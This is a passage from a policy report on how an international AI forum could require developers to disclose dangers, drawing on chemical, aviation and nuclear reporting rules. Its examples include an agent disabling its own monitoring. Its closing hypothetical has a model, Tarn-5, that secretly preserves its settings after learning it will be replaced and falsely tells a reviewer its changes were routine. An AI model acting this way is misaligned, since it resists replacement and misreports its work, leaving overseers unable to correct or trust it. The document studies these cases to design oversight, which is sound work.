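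Many developers will not have to use these standards. According to INC's *EU* (2026), a food trade association's summary, the rules now cover only companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in annual turnover. A European developer with 900 employees would be exempt, however dangerous its models were. Large companies based outside the EU must start reporting a year later, for 2028. Mondaq's *Omnibus I Update* gives 2027 as the expected date for a draft of their separate standards, so it is too early to know what OpenAI or Anthropic might have to report.

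The International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) writes standards for reporting to investors, and each country decides whether to make them compulsory. Under its *IFRS S1* (2023), a company reports only risks that could reasonably be expected to affect its own prospects, meaning its cash flows, access to finance or cost of capital. An AI developer would therefore report a danger to patients only if lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation could reasonably be expected to affect those prospects, including in the long term. Otherwise the danger would fall outside the standard, even if many patients could die. This test is close to the investor's test in American securities law.

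The third text, *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), is a draft from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies and civil society groups. It deliberately has no materiality test of its own and tells companies to use whichever definition already applies to them. The developer would therefore get the European answer if it reported under the European standards, and the ISSB's answer if it reported only to investors.

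The draft is more useful for deciding which harms to put first. It suggests considering how many people a harm affects, how grave it is, and whether it can be undone. The hospital danger is serious on all three, because many hospitals run similar software and patients could die. The draft also asks companies which thresholds trigger "Board attention, executive intervention, or public disclosure." A forum could usefully put that question to OpenAI, which has not explained the threshold that kept one of its Australian cases from being reported sooner.

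However, sustainability reports are a poor way to warn specialists. Partnership on AI itself considers them of limited use to safety researchers, who rely more on model cards and incident reports.

### The 30-day rule for chemicals

Since 1977, chemical companies in the United States have had to report evidence of danger without being asked. Under section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company that makes, processes or distributes a chemical must "immediately inform" the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) if it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. It does not have to report information it knows the agency already has. The EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances* explains that lawmakers were concerned about manufacturers that had been slow to disclose dangers, such as those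 of vinyl chloride, which caused a rare liver cancer in workers.

EPA's guidance from 2003 settles several questions that a duty for AI developers would also raise:

- **How certain the company must be.** It should not wait for conclusive proof, and preliminary results from an unfinished study can be enough.
- **Whose knowledge counts.** The company knows something as soon as any employee who can appreciate its significance knows it. California's SB 53 leaves this open for AI incidents.
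- **What makes a risk substantial.** The company considers how serious the effect is and how likely it is. For the gravest effects, such as cancer or birth defects, the fact that the chemical is on the market is enough evidence that people are exposed. The chemical's economic benefits don't count.
- **How fast "immediately" is.** The deadline is usually 30 calendar days, but companies must report emergency contamination by telephone as soon as they know of it.
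- **What stays secret.** EPA can publish most health and safety information even if the company calls it confidential, but it protects details of the manufacturing process.

EPA's *Reporting a TSCA Chemical Substantial Risk Notice* states that research and development is not exempt from reporting. An equivalent rule for AI could therefore cover a model that only the developer's staff use. If one of the developer's testers saw the model guide a novice into a hospital's network, the 30 days for reporting would start then, even if the tester's manager wanted to repeat the experiment.

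The rules also make it harder for a company to ignore its own staff. Employees are personally responsible for reporting unless the company has a proper internal procedure. Under that procedure, the company must tell employees whether it passed their information to the agency and, if it did not, remind them of their protected right to report it themselves.

Reporting is fairly cheap. In 2026 the EPA estimated that it would receive 552 notices a year from 35 companies and other respondents, which would cost them a total of about $2.8 million. Each notice would take roughly 50 hours of work and cost roughly $5,100. A frontier developer could easily afford this, although an AI report might take longer to write if the company had to remove details that would help an attacker.

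### How DuPont's blood tests reached the regulator

The best-known test of section 8(e) involved DuPont and PFOA, a chemical it used to make Teflon products at a plant in West Virginia. The dates come from an EPA memo that explains why the agency settled the case:

- June 15, 1981: DuPont had results from pregnant workers and their babies showing that PFOA passes from mother to fetus.
- 1987: The company understood that drinking water in homes near the plant contained more PFOA than its own guideline allowed. It confirmed this in 1988 and 1991.
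- October 3, 1996: DuPont settled earlier reporting violations under a special program for companies that searched their files. The agency still did not have the 1981 results.
- June 6, 1997: The agency had asked DuPont for "known toxicological information" about PFOA. The company's answer left out the blood results.
- March 6, 2001: Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained the documents in a lawsuit over contaminated water, sent them to the agency.

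The agency had lacked the information for almost 20 years. It already had evidence from laboratory animals that PFOA crossed the placenta, but none from humans. DuPont argued that the 1981 results only confirmed the animal data and did not prove a substantial risk.

In the 1997 exchange, DuPont left out the results even though a regulator with legal powers had asked for that kind of information. A delegate at an international forum who asked an AI developer a general question about safety would have much less power to get a full answer.

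In December 2005, the EPA announced that DuPont would pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend another $6.25 million on environmental projects (EPA, 2005). The penalty was the largest civil administrative penalty the agency had ever obtained under an environmental law. DuPont said it settled "without any admission of liability," according to ENR's *DuPont to Pay $10 Million Penalty in Settlement with EPA*. The company had annual sales of more than $25 billion, so the penalty equaled less than four hours of revenue.

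In theory, the penalty could have been much larger. At up to $27,500 a day, the maximum for withholding the 1981 results was $183.8 million. But a judge might have cut that maximum to $6.1 million by deciding that the withholding had not directly disrupted the agency's work, or to $16.6 million by counting only the last five years before the complaint. A daily fine for late reporting can therefore be weaker than it looks, because a company that keeps a secret long enough may be able to argue that most of the days no longer count.

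The special program was meant to address companies' complaint, recorded in EPA (1991), that high penalties discouraged them from checking old studies for results they should have reported. Their complaint supports the worry that a duty to disclose gives companies a reason not to look. The agency offered fixed penalties with a $1 million cap, and several companies paid the maximum. But years of changing guidance and waivers made it unclear what participants still had to report, which weakened the agency's case over DuPont's water tests. Any amnesty for AI developers that search their old records would need a clear scope and end date.

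Enforcement seems to have encouraged other companies to report. According to the settlement memo, there was a "significant increase" in notices and voluntary submissions after the first complaint against DuPont in July 2004, though the memo gives no figures. DuPont itself told the agency in May 2006 about more rat studies it had failed to submit, according to Reliable Plant, a trade website. Companies might have reported some of this information anyway, and an increase in notices does not show that anyone was safer as a result.

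The agency has also struggled to handle the notices it receives. It stopped publishing them in 2019 because it lacked resources, and resumed in January 2022 (EPA, 2022). In October 2025, it reported that it had cleared a backlog of more than 3,000 notices, 920 of which it flagged as being of high interest (EPA, 2025). Publication partly makes up for slow official review, because foreign governments and scientists can read the notices in a public database. A forum that received AI reports in confidence would have no outside readers to make up for its own delays.

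### Why pilots report their own mistakes

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, created a confidential reporting system. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so the FAA arranged for the space agency NASA to run the system from 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others can report anything they consider unsafe. NASA removes their names, looks for patterns, and warns the people who can fix the problem.

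In aviation, people who report their own violations get limited protection from punishment. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it to NASA within ten days, the FAA usually won't fine the pilot or suspend their license. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and a pilot who has broken the rules in the previous five years may not qualify. A separate FAA program lets airlines avoid fines if they disclose an unintentional violation before the agency learns of it and then correct the cause.

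NASA has received more than two million reports, so people clearly trust the system enough to use it. Its effect on accidents is harder to measure, because American airlines also got better aircraft, training and warning equipment over the decades in which they became much safer. The number of reports doesn't measure how often a problem happens, because reporting is voluntary and an increase may just mean that more people are willing to report.

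Reports also do not help if nobody acts on them. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found that voluntary reports and other data had recorded close encounters between planes and helicopters there for years.

The United crew's experience is the closest parallel for AI. If a developer's agent switches off its own monitoring in a test, the developer can warn its own engineers the same day, while a rival using similar software hears nothing. But aviation's protection mostly covers individuals, who see problems firsthand and often have no commercial reason to hide them. An AI engineer might be willing to report the test to an independent body, but would need protection from the employer as well as the government.

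### How governments warn each other about nuclear accidents

The Soviet Union did not publicly acknowledge the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant on April 26, 1986, until two days later, after workers at a Swedish power plant had detected radioactive contamination. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident that September, and more than 120 countries have since joined.

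The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release could cross a border and affect safety in another country. The government of the country where the accident happened must notify the countries that could be affected "forthwith," directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. It must then provide details such as the time, place and likely cause, some of which it can mark as confidential. The convention does not protect the plant's operator from liability, and it sets no penalty for a government that fails to notify others.

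There have been few serious accidents since 1986, so there is little evidence of how well the duty to give notice works. In one discouraging case, in autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium in the air. The International Atomic Energy Agency asked governments for information, and none reported an accident. Scientists later traced the most likely source to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear reprocessing plant. Russia denied responsibility. Russia could also argue that the convention would not have required notice anyway, because the levels measured elsewhere in Europe were too low to be dangerous.

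In both cases, other countries could at least tell that something had happened, but a failed safety test inside an AI company leaves nothing for a foreign monitoring station to detect.

The convention also comes too late for most known risks, because it applies only once an accident has happened. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that Japan's governance of nuclear power before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking of 'uncomfortable knowledge'." Early notification could not have brought that knowledge to other governments before the accident.

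A convention modeled on this one would have entitled Australia to hear about the Medicare breach, if the breach had been serious enough to qualify. But the duty to report would have fallen on the US government, which could have passed on only what OpenAI had told it. This is less of a problem with nuclear power because governments license every plant and usually have inspectors who know it well.

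### Which features suit evidence of danger

The table compares the three hazard systems with the European sustainability standards.

| System | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Protection for the reporter | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European sustainability standards | A material effect on people or on the company's finances | Once a year | The public | Can omit some commercially damaging information | Revised version is too new to judge |
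| US chemical law | Evidence that reasonably supports a substantial risk | Usually 30 days | The regulator, which publishes most of it | Secrecy for manufacturing details; employees may go to the regulator | More notices after the DuPont complaint, but a large backlog |
| Aviation reporting to NASA | Anything the reporter considers unsafe | Ten days to qualify for protection | A body that cannot punish the reporter | Anonymity and limited relief from penalties | Over two million reports; effect on accidents is unclear |
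| Nuclear convention | An accident that could affect another country | "Forthwith" | Governments that could be affected | Some details stay confidential | Few cases, and no government came forward in 2017 |

The chemical trigger is the best fit for known risks, because it depends on what a company has learned, not on whether anyone has been harmed. The hospital finding would have to be reported under it, but not under the incident rules in California or New York. The rule about whose knowledge counts is almost as valuable, because managers cannot delay a report by putting off their own review.

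To make such a duty less frightening, a single scheme could combine chemical law's penalties for staying silent with aviation's leniency toward people who report their mistakes. A developer that promptly reported its agent's break-in would get some relief from liability for the break-in itself, and one that concealed it would get none. The reviewers of the Australian breach recommended exploring something similar. The relief should be limited, because a company that could escape all liability by reporting would have less reason to prevent the next break-in.

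The nuclear convention is a good model for who should receive reports, because under it information goes to the countries at risk instead of staying with the company's home government. A forum could also adopt the European standards' principle that harm to other people is enough reason to report. Neither model has a timetable or trigger that would work for a failed safety test.

### Where AI differs

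AI has no agreed measure of severity. Chemical companies can compare a result with a list of serious effects and, for many pollutants, with official limits on concentration. Nuclear regulators rate events on an international scale from one to seven. Partnership on AI acknowledges that metrics for AI's effects are at an early stage and that many effects aren't suited to being measured in numbers. Kierans and colleagues defend the comparison with nuclear power but accept that the sources and likelihood of catastrophe can seem less clear for AI.

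This makes "substantial risk" harder to apply. Two developers could each find that their models help novices attack hospitals, and one might report it while the other decides not to because the novices could have managed with a search engine. The second developer might be right, but a government could not tell without seeing the test. People can agree more easily on whether something happened than on how dangerous it was, so a rule could list events, such as a novice completing a break-in during a test or an agent getting past a security control, and require a report whenever one occurs. The list would miss unfamiliar dangers, so it would work best alongside a general duty like the one for chemicals.

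The other difference is how quickly models change. PFOA is the same substance today as it was in 1981, and the blood results were still important when they reached the regulator in 2001. An AI developer may release several models in a year and update them between releases. A report that arrives a year late could describe a model that nobody uses anymore. Even a report that arrives within 30 days needs to specify which version the company tested and whether newer versions have the same problem.

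Under the chemical rules, companies do not have to report a result that confirms a well-established danger. That makes sense for a substance that doesn't change, but it would be a mistake for AI. If a developer had already reported that one model could guide a novice into a hospital's network, the same result from its successor would be new information, because it would mean that the developer had not fixed the problem. Even if the developer did fix it in the successor, the first report would still matter if the older model's weights had been released, because anyone with a copy could keep using that model.

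## How could a duty to disclose to an international forum be written?

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, drew up an early and detailed scheme for this kind of reporting. Kolt and two of the others worked on it at Google DeepMind, so it may reflect what a developer would tolerate. It sorts information by who should receive it:

- Only governments would learn how a developer builds and uses its models, including the data and computing power behind current and planned training runs.
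- Governments, participating developers and independent experts would all receive evidence of danger, such as test results, incidents, near misses and signs that a model can deceive people.
- The same three groups would learn about safeguards, including cases where a safeguard failed or the company never adopted it. This would cover many governance gaps.

Under the scheme Kolt and colleagues propose, developers would receive reports only if they contributed their own, which gives them a reason to join. But the scheme needs additions before an international forum could use it. Kolt and colleagues want the governments that receive reports to have secure systems and technical staff, and their examples are American and British agencies. Many countries at the UN Dialogue have neither the systems nor the staff. The scheme also doesn't specify when a developer should report.

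### What triggers a report

A drafter could require developers to report after harm, after a worrying finding, or on fixed dates. Harm is the easiest trigger to apply, but the developer of the hospital model would not have to report it until someone had used it in an attack.

The forum could use the thresholds in each company's safety framework to decide which findings must be disclosed, but companies would then be judging their own safeguards. Under Google DeepMind's framework, which Stelling and colleagues quote, the company will "aim to share" relevant information with governments if a model reaches one of its critical levels and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety." A company that trusted its safeguards could therefore stay silent, and no other government could check whether that trust was justified.

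A common list of dangerous abilities would be a firmer trigger for disclosure. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), written for a single government-led project, recommends a significant buffer between the abilities that trigger a report and those that trigger a pause. A company could then report without implying that it should already have stopped, and governments would have time to prepare. The forum would have to write the list itself. In mid-2025, xAI's was the only company framework that named its tests, and xAI had not decided which scores would require action.

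A bill already in Congress, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require developers to report dangerous capabilities to the Secretary of Commerce, along with security breaches and safety incidents, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The hospital finding would probably have to be reported.

Developers should have to disclose governance gaps on fixed dates, because a gap such as not testing a model in Creole involves no event that would trigger a report. Before each session, every developer could answer the same questions about which languages it had not tested, which safeguards no outsider had examined and which internal uses no person had reviewed. The last question is already attracting interest in Washington. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a plan from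 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation to make companies disclose how AI helps them develop new models.

### Whose knowledge counts, and how certain they must be

The duty could start when a danger becomes known to the board, to a designated safety officer, or, as in American chemical law, to any employee who understands its significance. A junior tester may misread a result, but the company could send a short preliminary notice and withdraw it if the tester was wrong.

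Unlike chemical regulators, AI regulators must deal with evidence that no person may have read, because models now run and grade many safety tests. A workable rule would treat a company as knowing about a result three days after its own software flags it as serious. The company could then not avoid the duty by leaving logs unread, and it would not be responsible for understanding billions of records at once.

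It matters just as much how certain a company must be before it has to report. Suppose that 50 novices try to break into a simulated hospital network with the model's help and three succeed, while none of another 50 succeed without it. If the model made no difference and three of the 100 were going to succeed anyway, there would be about a 12% chance that all three were in the group with the model. A health ministry would want to know about this result now, even though a scientist would want a larger experiment before publishing. Requiring a report when evidence "reasonably supports" a danger, as chemical law does, would cover this result. The company should include the numbers so that readers can see how weak the evidence is.

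### What the public, the forum and governments would see

A duty to disclose could leave out the details, which are mostly what attackers need. This would address the most common objection, that findings would help them. Under Kolt and colleagues' scheme, an incident report would describe the dangerous use but not the model's design or training methods. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) supported sharing general insights widely and detailed scenarios only with trusted technical bodies. Some wanted the threat models each audience receives to depend on its security clearance or legal role.

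Details about monitoring need particular care. Charnock and colleagues argue that a company can generally describe how it trains a model to behave without revealing specific weaknesses, but that describing how it monitors the model could help people or misaligned models evade that monitoring. A public description could also end up in a later model's training data.

Since the UN Dialogue is public, the drafter would have to choose who holds the confidential part:

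- **The company's home government.** *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends rapid disclosure to home governments when AI-accelerated research creates a potentially catastrophic risk. The home government can act quickly, but it may not tell anyone else.
- **A secretariat at the forum.** This treats countries more equally, but puts the most sensitive findings about every developer in one place, which spies would try to break into.
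- **Government testing institutes.** They have expert staff and already work together, but most countries do not have one.

The institutes are probably the best choice, provided that countries without one also get some of the information. To protect its hospitals, Latvia would need to know which software was vulnerable, how to fix it and whom to call, but it would not need the steps of the attack.

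Trade secrets are less of an obstacle to disclosure than companies suggest, because a forum rarely needs to know how a developer trained its model. However, some safeguards are also valuable research. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a new alignment technique. A company should be able to withhold such details if it labels each omission as either dangerous to publish or commercially sensitive. An evaluator with access to the full disclosure could then check the label.

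### Competition law

Sending reports to rival developers could worry their lawyers, because competition law restricts agreements and exchanges of sensitive information between competitors. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of an investigation may deter safety cooperation even if unfounded. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, nevertheless announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, but Felstead found very few public details about how it works.

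The current political argument is mostly about coordinated slowdowns rather than disclosure. AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption for coordinated slowdowns, though many would welcome official guidance. One cited a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected engineers' defense that a ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

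A duty to report dangers is much easier to defend, because no company has to agree to delay a product. The drafter could reduce the remaining risk by keeping prices, customers, launch dates and spending plans out of the reports, and having companies file them with an official body that passes them on. In the United States, the Justice Department could also tell companies in a business review letter whether it would challenge the arrangement.

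Some senators want firmer antitrust protection for AI developers. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) describes an attempt to include a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill. A separate bill from Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, would give developers a defense in court if they collaborated in good faith "exclusively to address a covered AI-security risk" (Senator Schiff's office, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager*, 2026). *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports the bill. The senator's summary emphasizes Chinese companies copying American models, so a forum would need to check whether the defense also covered collaboration on a model that deceives its own developer.

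### Lawsuits and the right not to speak

Companies fear being sued over what they report, so Kolt and colleagues propose laws that would protect them from that liability. The participants in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* supported similar protection.

An international forum cannot grant this protection, because national courts would hear the lawsuits. It could ask its members to pass a limited rule that bars victims from using the report itself as evidence but lets them prove the same facts with test records and witnesses. US law already keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages. If the rule also protected the underlying facts, a company could report them to the forum and escape responsibility for harming people.

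Companies can also face legal risk if they stay silent. Kierans and colleagues point to a 1932 case in which American judges found a tugboat's owner negligent because the boat had no working radio, even though most tugboats at the time had none. A court could similarly decide that a careful AI developer would have warned others, even if its competitors had not. Kierans and colleagues also cite research suggesting that thorough safety records can reduce a nuclear operator's liability and help it get insurance.

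The First Amendment limits the US government's power to make companies speak. Courts are most tolerant of rules that require factual, uncontroversial information, under a test the Supreme Court set out in *Zauderer* (1985). In 2015 a federal appeals court struck down part of an SEC rule that made companies describe some products as not found to be "conflict free," meaning their minerals might have financed armed groups. In 2024 another appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech.

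A drafter could avoid much of this First Amendment problem by asking for facts. A requirement to report that a model hid its actions in 36 of 600 tests is easier to defend than a requirement to call the model unacceptably dangerous. The problem would mainly arise if Congress or a state made filing compulsory. The First Amendment does not bind the UN, which could require a report from any company that chose to attend.

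### Deadlines and updates

The duty should probably have two deadlines, because a single one would force a choice between speed and accuracy. The House bill would give developers seven days after discovery, which is long enough for a short confidential notice. A full report could follow within 30 days.

The forum also has to decide which changes are important enough to require an update. Charnock and colleagues cite a proposal under which a company files a new report whenever something invalidates its published safety case, its evidence-based argument that a model is safe. The length of the report would depend on how much had changed, so a company with nothing new to report could confirm the old one. They would still require a report if the company started using its model for a new kind of sensitive work. Otherwise a developer could let a model rewrite its own monitoring software without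 reporting it, on the grounds that the overall risk was the same.

Companies should also have to confirm shortly before each session that their reports are up to date. Delegates could then rely on the reports to include even findings that were only a few days old.

### Who checks the reports

The easiest check is for the forum's staff to confirm that a company answered every question. This would expose blank answers, but detecting false ones requires access to the company's records.

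National governments are moving in this direction. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's SB 53, describes an approach in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and governments verify their claims. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would require audits (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). Kolt and colleagues suggest that auditors approved by regulators could help detect false reports.

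A forum could ask a testing institute or independent evaluator to check a few important claims in each report. The forum would then publish one of three results for each claim: the evaluator confirmed it, could not confirm it, or did not get access. Publishing the third result would give delegates useful information without revealing any secrets. The evaluator should choose which claims to check, because a company would suggest the ones it was sure about.

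### Employees as a check on omissions

An auditor may not know that a failed test exists, but the people who ran it do. They need to be able to report it safely, and the laws in force protect them unevenly:

- **California** protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic dangers or violations of SB 53. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies.
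- **New York** is an exception among the states because its general whistleblower law covers dangers to the public that break no law, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, note.
- **The European Union** has protected people who report violations of the AI Act since August 2, 2026, and the AI Office runs an anonymous channel. EU law protects those who go public only in limited cases, such as imminent danger.
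- **US securities law** protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against investors. The SEC also pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting fines and awarded about $600 million in 2023, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

None of these laws clearly protects an employee who gives the results of a failed test to a delegate in New York. A federal proposal from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger, even if the company had broken no law. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons offered a similar measure, which would also cover contractors, as an amendment to the defense bill.

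Contracts can also discourage people from speaking up. Sayidali and colleagues recount how Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. A forum could require each company to declare that it will not use such agreements against anyone who reports a danger to an authority.

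*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. Its findings suggest that whistleblower programs work better with rewards, legal protection, anonymous reporting, enough staff, and advice for people who are still deciding. The cases cover people who came forward, so they reveal less about why others stayed silent.

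A forum could also require the company to show each report to the employees whose finding it describes and give them a few days to attach a correction, anonymously if they wished. For more serious disputes, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that employees visit a building secured by the verifier, because the company could be watching their screens and messages.

### What could follow a breach

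A better first step than expelling a company would be to take away its speaking slot and its access to other developers' reports while still requiring it to answer questions. Expulsion would deprive the forum of the company's evidence, and a company that dislikes questions might be glad to leave.

The forum could publicize breaches at almost no cost and without a court by listing which companies reported on time, which were late and which refused. Before naming a company, it should let the company respond, because even a false accusation could move share prices.

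Kolt and colleagues suggest something like a bond, which developers would pay in advance and get back gradually as they took part in good faith. The amount would have to depend on the company's size, because at its third-quarter revenue, Anthropic would earn back a lost $10 million bond in about 77 minutes.

National law can impose heavier penalties, but few countries have a suitable law. Of the jurisdictions covered by *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), only the EU has a law in force that requires AI providers to report serious incidents. Brazil and Japan have reporting duties for public bodies, and South Korea has one for financial companies. Forum members could agree to make knowingly filing a false report an offense. Until then, the most promising options would be existing rules against misleading the public or investors, such as the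 one in SB 53.

### Companies that stay away or come from outside

If disclosure is a condition of participation, a company could avoid it by not participating. Kolt and colleagues note that no developer wants to expose its failures unless its competitors do the same, and they suggest that developers commit together in advance. The forum could make this easier by having the duty take effect only once a set number of frontier developers, perhaps five, had accepted it. No developer would have to go first, but a few could delay the duty for everyone by refusing to sign. The duty would therefore also need a date after which it applied to those that had signed, even if the number had not been reached.

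Governments could give companies another reason to join by buying AI services only from those that file reports. This would pressure large developers, which want government contracts, but would do little to persuade a company that gives its model away.

Companies from countries outside the forum are a bigger problem for a small group such as the Paris Call's signatories than for the UN, which includes almost every country. Members could apply the duty to any developer that offers a model in their territory, as the EU's AI Act does. This would cover an American or Chinese company without its government's agreement, though its home country's laws might restrict what it could send abroad.

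That still leaves open-weight models, which people can download even if the developer never does business in the country. Member governments could test those models themselves, file their own reports and invite the developer to correct any errors. They could not learn everything the developer knew, but they could find many of the same dangers because they would have the model.

### A worked example

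Suppose a developer called Tarnbrook has an unreleased model, Tarn-5. On April 12, 2027, three weeks before the UN Dialogue's New York session, Tarnbrook's testers discover that the model can hide its aims. They had given it a coding task and let it find a memo about plans to replace it. In some runs, the model secretly added code to preserve its settings, then told a reviewer it had made only routine changes.

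California's incident rule would not cover this behavior, because the testers had provoked it. Under the duty described here, Tarnbrook would send a short confidential notice by April 19 and could file the following report on April 28. Several of its fields come from the European Code's incident reports, which *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) summarizes.

| Field | Tarnbrook's entry |
|---|---|
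| Model and use | Tarn-5, version of April 6, 2027. We have not released it. About 900 employees use it, mostly to write code. |
| Finding | The model hid its actions from a reviewer in 36 of 600 test runs (6%). Our previous model did so in 3 of 600 (0.5%). |
| Safeguards | Our monitoring software caught 27 of the 36 cases and missed 9 (25%). |
| Certainty | A second team repeated the test and found a rate of 5%. We have found no case in ordinary use, but we have searched only the past 30 days of records. |
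| Known gaps | We tested only in English. No outside evaluator has repeated the test. Nobody outside the company reviews our decision to keep using the model. |
| Action so far | A person now reviews every change that Tarn-5 makes to our training or monitoring code. We have postponed the release. |
| Advice to others | Developers with similar monitoring should test whether it detects false accounts of completed work. |
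| Information withheld | The memo's wording and the pattern in the missed cases (dangerous to publish); our training method (commercially sensitive). |
| Next update | May 28, or within seven days if we find a case in ordinary use. |
| Signed by | The chief executive and the head of safety testing. The testers have read this report and added no correction. |

Each recipient would see a different amount:

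| Recipient | What it sees |
|---|---|
| The public and all delegations | The whole table above. Delegations can also question Tarnbrook at the session. |
| Other developers that file reports | The same table, plus a general description of the test and the type of monitoring that failed, but no code, release date or training method |
| Government testing institutes with secure systems | The full test records, including the nine missed cases, and access to Tarn-5 to repeat the test |
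| Governments without an institute | The public table, a contact at an institute that has the full records, and a direct warning if the behavior appears in a product used in their country |

A company would be most tempted to leave out the figures for missed cases. Without a form that required them, Tarnbrook could have written that its monitoring "detected deceptive behavior during testing," which would be true and sound reassuring. Because the form requires these figures, Tarnbrook could hide them only by leaving a visible blank or lying in a document signed by its chief executive.

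The example also shows why the forum needs a separate deadline before each session. Thirty days from April 12 is May 12, so without a pre-session deadline, Tarnbrook could have attended the whole session without mentioning the finding, then filed its full report eight days after the session ended.
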